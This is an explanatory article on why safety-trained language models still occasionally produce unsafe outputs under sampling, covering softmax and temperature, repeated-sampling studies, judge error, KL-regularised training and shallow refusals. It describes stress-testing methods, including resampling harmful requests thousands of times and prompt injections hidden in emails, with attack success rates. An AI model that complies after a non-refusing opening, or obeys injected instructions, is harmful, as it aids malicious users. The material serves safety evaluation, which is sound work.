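# Rare unsafe outputs from language models: why sampling still reaches them after training, and how their probability is assessed

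## How language models sample text, and what counts as a rare unsafe output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, and in most products it picks each piece partly at random. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on these models. If a user asks one of them the same question twice, the wording of the two answers will usually differ. Most of these differences are harmless, but a model that has refused a request for bomb-making instructions thousands of times may supply them on another try. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, which has made unsafe answers much less common but has not eliminated them.

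Under ordinary sampling, the probability of an unsafe output remains above zero after training for practically every model and prompt, because of the formula that produces the probabilities. This alone is no cause for alarm. People often confuse a probability above zero with one large enough to matter. Whether it is large enough depends on the model, the prompt and how many times people ask, and can only be determined by measurement.

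### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. Engineers call these numbers logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

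P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between logits and makes the draw more predictable, while raising it has the opposite effect.

Take a request that a model ought to refuse, and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens could open the answer: "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with a logit of 10, "Sorry" with 8, and "Sure" with 1. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

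| Temperature | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | about 1 in 67 million |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 26.7% | about 1 in 124 |

Real vocabularies are far bigger than the one in this example, and an answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, but the same pattern holds. Temperature changes the probability of the most likely token modestly and the probabilities of unlikely tokens enormously. In the example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes "Sure" about 7,000 times less likely. A failure rate measured at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another.

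Softmax gives every token some probability, however low its logit, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. (A computer's rounding can turn the very smallest values into zero.) Any sequence of tokens can therefore be sampled in principle. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to all possible outputs for one fixed prompt, and its support is the set of outputs whose probability is above zero. Under plain sampling, the support includes unsafe text for every prompt, which is all that the first of the two claims means. That claim would also be true of a model whose chance of an unsafe answer was one in 10⁵⁰, which is too low for anyone ever to see one.

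After each draw, the program adds the new token to the text and the model computes fresh logits for the next position. This goes on until the program draws a special token that ends the output or reaches a length limit. One complete output sampled in this way is a trajectory. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write its probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an output x of m tokens and a prompt c:

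P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can alter everything after it. If the model samples "Sure" despite its low probability, "here" may be quite likely as the next token. An answer that complies with a harmful request can therefore consist of one improbable token followed by two hundred fairly likely ones.

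A product of this length also shrinks quickly. A 200-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, and it could be an ordinary polite refusal. Risk therefore depends on the total probability of all the unsafe texts, not on how improbable any one of them is. There may be a great many of these texts, most differing only in phrasing.

Greedy decoding is a common alternative to plain sampling. It takes the most probable next token at every step instead of drawing one at random, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. That output doesn't show how probable the model's other possible outputs are.

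Truncation limits sampling to the most probable next tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It keeps either a fixed number of tokens or the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. Every other token gets probability zero, so some unsafe outputs become impossible, but any made up entirely of kept tokens can still be sampled.

### Safety training, and what it can cover

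Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to predict the next token in a huge body of text, some of which is harmful. Safety training follows, usually in two stages. In the first, supervised training, developers supply prompts paired with answers they approve of, and training raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model samples its own outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, often from a second model trained on human preferences. Training then makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable.

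Both stages change the parameters that produce the logits, without adding a list of forbidden texts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so safety training can improve answers to prompts that were never in the data. Sharing parameters also makes it hard to predict from the data how training will affect the answers to any particular prompt.

The phrase "covered in training" is ambiguous. It can mean that the training data contained a prompt's exact wording, a paraphrase of it, or just many requests on the same subject. Here, a covered prompt is one that was in the safety training data or close to many prompts that were. There is no agreed threshold for "close", and a human reader's sense of similarity is not a safe standard. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no attempt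 to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Training also covers only some of the possible outputs. Even for a prompt that appears word for word in the data, a supervised example provides only one or a few approved answers, and reinforcement learning scores only the outputs the model happened to sample. An unsafe answer with a probability of one in a million will most likely never be sampled during training, and so never receive a low reward.

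### The harm probability of a prompt

The quantity to assess is the chance that one sampled output to a given prompt is unsafe. For a prompt c, this harm probability is

p(c) = P[judge labels the sampled output unsafe, given prompt c]

which equals the sum of P(x | c) over every output x that the judge labels unsafe. Angell and colleagues use the same definition under the name query-risk.

The prompt c is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including any hidden instructions from the developer and the earlier turns of a conversation. Changing any of this makes c a different prompt. The model version, the temperature and any truncation also have to stay fixed, since each of them affects the output distribution.

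The judge is the person, classifier or model that labels an output safe or unsafe. Automatic judges commonly return a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold at which an output counts as unsafe. In their tests on harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted an output as harmful at 0.75 or above. Liu and colleagues define the rare event more generally, as the set of outputs whose score reaches a stated threshold. A different threshold would have given either team a different harm probability for the same model. A statement that a model "fails one time in 10,000" is therefore incomplete without the prompt, the sampling settings and the judge.

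No fixed threshold defines a rare unsafe output. Angell and colleagues report prompts for which the first harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, and Liu and colleagues use a probability of around one in 100,000 as their example of an event that takes a lot of computation to measure by simple counting. In practice, a failure is rare if the number of samples a developer would normally test is unlikely to include it.

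### What repetition does to a small probability

Suppose that n outputs are independent draws, each with the same harm probability p. The expected number of unsafe outputs is n × p. The chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

These are different quantities. With p at one in a million and n at one million, the expected number is exactly 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If a service had a million such draws a day, it would get through roughly 37% of days with no failure, have one failure on another 37%, and have two or more on the remaining 26%, which averages out to one a day. The two quantities nearly coincide only when n × p is well below 1, as the first rows of this table show for p = 10⁻⁶:

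| Number of draws | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A laboratory that samples a thousand outputs would almost certainly miss this failure, even though it would almost certainly occur in a service that produces ten million outputs from the same model.

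### Which prompt arrives, and which output follows

The table assumes a single value of p, whereas a deployed model receives many different prompts. Chance therefore enters twice: once in which prompt arrives, and again in which output the program draws for it. Angell and colleagues treat these as two separate axes of safety evaluation and observe that most earlier work explored the first, gathering varied or hostile prompts but sampling only one output or a few for each. If D(c) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt c, the average failure rate in deployment combines both:

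average rate = Σ D(c) × p(c), summed over all prompts

Two models with the same average rate of unsafe outputs can distribute them very differently across prompts. One model might have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe output on every prompt, while another always gives an unsafe output on one prompt in a million and never does on the rest. Both have an average rate of 10⁻⁶, and a test that draws a million prompts at random and samples each once has a 63% chance of finding a failure in either model. If the test instead draws one prompt at random and samples it a million times, the chance of finding a failure is still 63% for the first model but one in a million for the second.

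Users of the first model can do little to raise its failure rate except ask again. Someone who happens to find the second model's bad prompt can share it, which changes D(c) and raises the average failure rate even though the model is unchanged. Independence fails here as well, because people copy prompts from one another and regenerate answers they dislike.

OpenAI's latest published daily count for ChatGPT, from July 2025, is more than 2.5 billion messages from over half a billion users (OpenAI, 2025). That figure is probably well out of date. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported in November 2026, from an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, that the service had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, but gave no new message count. Liu and colleagues use the 2.5 billion figure to show that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur thousands of times a day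 (2,500 at that volume).

That sum is correct only if one in a million is the average over all messages. Most measured failure rates are not such averages, because researchers obtain them by sending models harmful requests, which most people don't send. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. These categories describe topics, and a dangerous question could fall under any of the three, so the study does not give the share of harmful requests. Still, its findings make it implausible that a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests resembles ordinary traffic.

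Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. If one message in 10,000 is a harmful request and the model answers one in 10,000 of those unsafely, then 2.5 billion messages a day include 250,000 harmful requests, and about 25 of them get an unsafe answer. Multiplying the rate measured on harmful requests by all the messages would give 250,000 unsafe answers, 10,000 times too many. Ordinary messages still need a rate of their own, and even a very small one can matter. At one failure in 100 million, they would add another 25 unsafe answers a day, as many as the harmful requests produce, and a benchmark of harmful requests would not detect any of them.

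## Testing one prompt many times instead of once

Most safety tests send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Angell and colleagues ran such a test, then sent each request 10,000 times. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful questions, without adding jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around safety training. One request asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They tested five small open models with safety training: two Llama models from Meta and one each from Alibaba (Qwen), Microsoft (Phi) and the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo).

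The single answer was generated with greedy decoding, and the 10,000 were sampled at temperature 1.0 with the same wording and settings every time. This produced over three million sampled answers per model, far too many for people to read, so the judge was a small language model fine-tuned to grade how much an answer would help someone with bad intentions.

| Model | Requests with an unsafe greedy answer | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 |
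|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is an increase from 5 requests to about 230. The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one unsafe answer, so a request with one unsafe answer in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000. The 74.0% therefore does not mean that the model answers three-quarters of harmful requests unsafely. A request with a harm probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer in this test, and a request at one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance. The column is thus roughly a count of the requests whose harm probability is one in 10,000 or higher. The other 26% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B may have harm probabilities too low for 10,000 samples to detect.

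The two columns also differ in whether the answers were chosen greedily or sampled. A request with a harm probability of 30% can still have a safe greedy answer, and a handful of samples would probably expose the harm. But the number of requests with an unsafe answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples, which means many of the failures were rare.

### Why the safety ranking of models can change

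Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to the same number of requests. With repeated sampling, Llama gave unsafe answers to fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more beyond that.

A ranking can change in this way because models differ in how they spread their failures over requests. Take two invented models and 100 harmful requests. Model A has a harm probability of one in two on 10 of the requests and practically zero on the rest. Model B has a harm probability of one in 1,000 on 80 requests and practically zero on the other 20. The expected number of requests with at least one unsafe answer is then:

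| Answers per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 80 |

Model A looks far worse than model B in a test with one answer per request, but model B looks worse from about 130 answers per request on. Each ranking is correct for a different kind of use. Model A will give about 60 times as many unsafe answers as model B if each user asks once, but model B will eventually help with eight times as many requests as model A if someone asks the same thing thousands of times. Which model is safer therefore depends on which of these situations the developer is worried about.

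### What 20 answers can find

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used far fewer repeats and asked how often a single answer would mislead a tester. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1.0. A larger language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

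On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Counting only the five answers at a single temperature, the share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Decoding at temperature 0 is greedy, so it should give the same answer every time. Larsen says the answers probably vary because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also added noise, giving mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen's five greedy answers were identical.

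Much of the instability involves partial help. If answers are labelled only safe or unsafe, the overall share of prompts whose label changes falls from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial help counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% when it counts as safe. Instability also varies by subject, and it is less worrying for copyright than for weapons. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this standard, 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

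Larsen also compared single answers with the majority label among all 20 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B they agreed 92.5% of the time, so a test with one answer per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. When single answers were compared with the majority of five answers at the same temperature, agreement ranged from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt when a test mixes temperatures. Using three raised agreement to 95.1%.

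This advice is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. If a model refuses a prompt 19 times and complies once, the majority label is refusal, and the one answer that revealed the problem counts as the misclassification. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in three answers and a 2% chance of appearing in 20. The same limit affects another of Larsen's results. Among prompts that produced any full compliance, an attacker would need a median of two attempts. Since 20 answers mostly catch common failures, that median leaves out most of the prompts that would need thousands of attempts.

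### False alarms and the meaning of "unsafe"

A judge that scores 10,000 answers to each request has 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If a model answered every request safely but the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm, and the model would look about as bad as Qwen2.5-7B does in the first table. Researchers who have measured a judge's error rate can correct for it. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible but don't give its error rate. One of the unsafe answers they print, with a score of 0.75, introduces the general steps for making a fake ID, but the printed text ends before the first step.

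Their results suggest a limit on how much of the effect could be false alarms. The judge flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were equally common for every model, they could account for at most 17.9% of requests for any of them. Most of the 74.0% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B would then be genuine. But judges may not treat all models' answers alike. Larsen found that the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of such pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

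There is more direct evidence in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, who applied three automatic judges to an older model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. They sent it 50 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, none of the judges found a failure. With 100 answers per request, the results were:

| Judge | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 100 |
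|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which flags any answer without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A larger language model following StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the answers the automatic judges flagged were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researcher judged that keyword matching was wrong about more than half of the requests, but this judgment was subjective, and Nguyen and colleagues don't treat it as a proper validation. Even so, 42% is far from zero, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The effect also occurred despite truncation, which limited sampling at each step to at most the 40 most probable tokens, narrowed further to the smallest group with 90% of the probability.

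A judge that follows its instructions correctly can also count answers as failures that most people wouldn't call harmful. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by risk category. Each model gave 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The definition of failure included gibberish and answers to harmful requests that gave no direct help but never explicitly refused.

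At temperature 0, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's were failures by this definition. Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals, and most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. If only harmful content counts as a failure, the rates fall to 5.4% and 1.3%, and Gemma's rate goes from 2.5 times GPT-OSS's to more than four times.

Broadwater contrasts these rates with a shallow test of three answers per prompt, in which Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, and concludes that shallow tests can hide failures. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because drawing more answers makes an average failure rate more precise but does not systematically raise it. A safe answer scores one point, a missing refusal half a point and any other failure nothing, so the labels from the 100-answer test imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The shallow scores should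 have been close to these, and the gap suggests that the two tests scored answers differently. Drawing more answers does raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, which was higher in the deeper test for all four models.

Raising the temperature did not always increase failures. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. Even after an improbable opening, a harmful answer is useful only if the long run of tokens that follows makes sense.

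### Repeated attempts on frontier models

None of the models in these four studies is among the strongest available in late 2026. For the strongest models, developers publish some results from repeated attempts in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, covers several such tests.

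Two of them measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads during a task. In the first, the security company Gray Swan used attacks that had worked in public competitions. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Against the earlier Claude Opus 5, it was 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

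In the second, harsher test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, having already trained on them against earlier Claude models. With Anthropic's injection detectors off, 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in its thinking mode, but 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every scenario had carried the same 2.68% risk per attempt, nearly all 40 would have had at least one, so the risk must have been much higher in some scenarios than in others. With the detectors on, 0.39% of attempts succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success. In both tests the attacks varied between attempts, so the results reflect both differences between prompts and the randomness of sampling.

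Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, running each prompt 10 times. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs, which leaves 59 without a refusal. The average doesn't show whether those came from six prompts that the model almost never refused or from 59 prompts that it failed to refuse once each.

When Fable 5.1 had no hidden instructions from a developer, 94.67% of its answers to plainly worded harmful requests in seven languages were harmless, a failure rate of about 5.3%. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai website, 99.53% were harmless, a failure rate of about 0.5%. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail. Under that grading, finding failures in a frontier model doesn't take thousands of repeats. But these averages can't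 show how many of the requests would produce a failure at least once in 10,000 attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Angell and colleagues did not check whether any model's safety training data included their 313 requests or close variants. Four of the five models gave safe greedy answers to at least 98% of the requests, so safety training probably influenced those answers, but it could have done so through examples of other requests. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that training may suppress harmful answers without ruling them out. Alternatively, the training data may not have covered requests like these. Repeated sampling can show that a model sometimes answers a prompt unsafely, but other tests are needed to find out which explanation is right.

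## Finding the cause when the prompt was covered in training

A developer may find that a harmful request which the model answers unsafely about once in 10,000 tries appears word for word in the safety training data. This can happen even if nothing went wrong, because ordinary training on a prompt lowers the probability of unsafe answers without bringing it to zero. The probability can remain above zero for several reasons, and longer training helps with only some of them, so it is worth finding out which one applies.

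A useful explanation has to show why a prompt produces an unsafe answer once in 10,000 tries instead of once in a trillion. Softmax can't explain the difference, because it keeps unsafe answers possible for every prompt.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers want one. If training maximised reward alone, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Models that researchers trained in this way lost fluency and variety. With the penalty, training maximises

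average reward under π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every output, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

For any one prompt, this objective has an exact solution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof: differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of one output, keeping the total probability at one, and set the result to zero. This makes log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equal to r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output, where r(y) is the output's reward. Taking exponentials gives

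π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training multiplies each output's starting probability by a positive factor. A bad reward makes this factor small but never zero, so the best model under this objective gives nonzero probability to exactly the same outputs as the starting model.

To see how small the factor gets, suppose the starting model answers a request unsafely 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Suppose also that all safe answers earn the same reward and all unsafe answers earn less by a fixed gap. Dividing the formula for unsafe answers by the formula for safe ones removes Z:

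unsafe odds after training = unsafe odds before × exp(−gap / β)

| Reward gap | Unsafe odds at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 5β | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10β | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 19.3β | 10⁻⁹ |
| Infinite | 0 |

Whether the penalty explains a real failure therefore depends on the ratio of the gap to β, which varies widely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained two small models with different reward models and penalties. For one, rewards usually ran from about −10 to 10 and β was 2, so the best and worst answers were about 10β apart. For the other, rewards ran from about −7 to 7 and β was 0.2, so the gap was about 70β and the factor was smaller than 10⁻³⁰. That is too small for the penalty to explain why a model fails once in 10,000 tries.

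Errors in the reward can matter more than the penalty. If unsafe answers earn different rewards, the formula averages exp(r/β) over them, and the answers that score best dominate the average. If one in 1,000 of the unsafe answers in the 10β example wrongly scores as well as a safe answer, the unsafe odds rise to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, 23 times higher than before. Widening the gap for all the other unsafe answers can't bring the odds below 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that reward errors do more damage as the penalty gets weaker. A developer can check for this cause by running the unsafe answers found in testing through the reward model. If some of them score well, the training worked as designed but optimized for the wrong reward.

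Real training may also fall short of the ideal the formula describes, because practical algorithms, as Fan notes, only approximate the objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall on a safety dataset called BeaverTails, using PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. For a given distance from the starting model, both achieved substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum. Drawing several answers from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to that maximum. Average reward is weak evidence about rare outputs, but the result does mean a developer can't take a trained model's harm probability from the table above.

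Korbak and colleagues also describe a target that forbids some outputs outright. It multiplies the starting probability of each acceptable output by one and of each banned output by zero. A network that ends in a softmax can only approach this target. A filter that discards banned outputs and samples again matches it, at least for the outputs the filter detects.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a result by Wolf and colleagues that if training weakens a bad behaviour without removing it, it can't guarantee safety against people who craft prompts to bring the behaviour back.

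### Why progress slows as failures become rare

Without a penalty, the ideal unsafe probability is zero, but training approaches it more and more slowly. One prompt with two possible outcomes, safe and unsafe, is enough to show why. Let z be the safe outcome's logit minus the unsafe outcome's logit. At temperature 1, softmax makes the unsafe probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(z))

Training lowers p by raising z. From the formula, a small rise in z lowers p by p(1 − p) times that rise.

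Supervised training on safe answers minimises a loss called cross-entropy, which here is −log(1 − p). The slope of this loss with respect to z is −p, so gradient descent raises z at a speed proportional to p. Multiplying the two effects, and choosing units of time that absorb the learning rate, gives

dp/dt = −p²(1 − p)

which is close to −p² when p is small. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe leads to nearly the same equation. The average reward is 1 − p and its slope is p(1 − p), so dp/dt = −p²(1 − p)², which is again close to −p².

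One factor of p comes from the shape of softmax and would, on its own, make p shrink by a constant percentage per unit of time. The other comes from the gradient, which gets weaker as there is less left to correct, and this is what causes the slowdown. The solution for small p is that 1/p grows by one per unit of time, so that p is eventually about 1/t. Starting from 20%:

| Unsafe probability | Training time needed |
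|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |

A run that has reached one in 10,000 would need to be ten times as long to reach one in 100,000.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved the reinforcement learning version for any finite number of outputs, assuming that each output has its own logit and that training uses the exact gradient, with no sampling. The shortfall in average reward then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t, the number of updates. With a learning rate of at most 1, it also stays above Δ²/(6t) once t is large enough, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. In the two-outcome example, the shortfall is p and Δ is 1, so p stays above 1/(6t) once t is large enough.

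The constant in the upper bound can be very large. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, training was close to the best output after 100 updates. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, training first moved towards the output with reward 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Something similar could happen if a reward model scores a polite refusal that includes a harmful detail almost as highly as a clean refusal.

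Mei and colleagues also show that adding a bonus for randomness makes training converge exponentially fast. But with the bonus, training converges to a model that gives every output some probability, so an unsafe output's probability settles sooner but stays above zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a supervised version. When a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, its cross-entropy loss falls as 1/t and its weights grow without limit. For small p the loss is almost equal to p, so this matches the two-outcome result. They also trained a multi-layer network to recognise images and describe its loss as falling roughly as 1/t, but the loss they report fell faster, from 0.1 after 50 passes through the data to 0.00003 after 4,000. That is a drop of more than 3,000-fold for 80 times as much training.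 The 1/t rule explains why progress slows, but it isn't reliable enough to forecast how long a real model needs to train.

Language models depart from these assumptions in at least two ways. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on requests that still fail often can also reduce failures on a request that rarely fails. Training the model to be more helpful can instead increase those failures, if it makes the model more likely to answer.

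Developers also commonly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the gradient shrinks smoothly, this division cancels most of the shrinkage. In the two-outcome example, z would then rise at a roughly constant speed and p would fall exponentially, without the 1/t slowdown.

### When training hardly ever samples a failure

Adam can't supply information missing from the training samples, even though it can enlarge a small gradient. In the calculations above, the gradient includes every possible output, weighted by its probability. In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from the outputs the model produces during training. Suppose training draws 64 answers to a prompt at each of 1,000 updates. If the harm probability is one in 100,000, those 64,000 answers contain 0.64 unsafe ones on average, and there is a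 53% chance that they contain none.

Training then has no unsafe answer to penalise. In RLOO, a common method, the update for each answer depends on how its reward compares with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If all 64 answers are safe and earn equal rewards, the update is zero. In practice safe answers earn somewhat different rewards, so the model keeps changing, but it mostly learns which style of refusal scores best. Zhao and colleagues point out that an output never sampled in training can lose probability only indirectly, when other outputs gain probability or when a change to similar outputs also affects it. Supervised training avoids this problem because it raises the probability of the approved answers whether or not the model ever samples an unsafe one.

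Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on a model and task small enough for them to calculate the probability of a bad output instead of estimating it. They trained DistilGPT2, a small and fairly old model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its output to two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list they chose, mostly swear words. They added up the probabilities that each listed token would come first. Then, for each of the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens, they added its probability multiplied by the chance that a listed token would follow. The total had no sampling error, and no judge had to interpret the text. The reward came from a separate classifier of toxic language, and each update used 500 samples.

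RLOO and PPO quickly reduced the probability of a bad output early in training, but hardly reduced it any further after that. The prompt was covered in the strictest sense, because the model trained only on that prompt.

The main test had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the plateau. All the runs used Adam, which makes the simple 1/t slowdown an unlikely cause. Rare sampling fits better. Zhao and colleagues support this explanation with a method they call RePULSe, which adds a step that deliberately searches for bad outputs. With it, the probability kept falling to a much lower level. The model, prompt and classifier were the same, so they hadn't prevented the probability from falling further.

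The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no difference between a model that had stopped improving and one that was still getting safer. It is uncertain how far the result applies to large models, because DistilGPT2 is tiny and avoiding swear words in a two-token answer is much simpler than refusing a dangerous request.

Developers can look for this cause in a real model's training logs. If the model produced thousands of answers to the prompt late in training and none was unsafe, more training of the same kind will probably do little to reduce the remaining failures. If one answer in 100,000 is unsafe, a batch of 500 samples contains an unsafe answer only about once every 200 updates.

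### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

The opening of an answer often decides whether the rest is harmful. Ignoring answers that begin with a refusal and then help anyway, the harm probability is

P(unsafe) ≈ P(non-refusing opening) × P(unsafe, given that opening)

Training can make an unsafe answer rare by reducing the chance of a non-refusing opening, while leaving an unsafe continuation almost as likely as before once such an opening occurs. If a non-refusing opening has a probability of one in 10,000 and leads to an unsafe answer half the time, the probability of an unsafe answer is one in 20,000. If training had also reduced the chance of an unsafe continuation to 1%, that probability would be one in a million.

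Qi and colleagues described this pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They worked mainly with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2 models, which they could compare before and after safety training. Gan and colleagues summarize the pattern as a shortcut in which safety training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens enough to trigger a refusal but leaves the model's harmful knowledge intact.

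The way training works makes this likely. A supervised example of a refusal contains no text that follows "Sure, here is", so it teaches the model nothing directly about how to continue from there. The later tokens of the refusal also teach it little, because even the starting model can predict fairly well what comes after "I can't help with", which leaves little error to correct. Under the assumptions of a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a fixed number of gradient steps changes mainly the early tokens, whether developers use supervised examples or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the pattern to a training signal that weakens along the answer, so that later positions keep some of the starting model's preferences.

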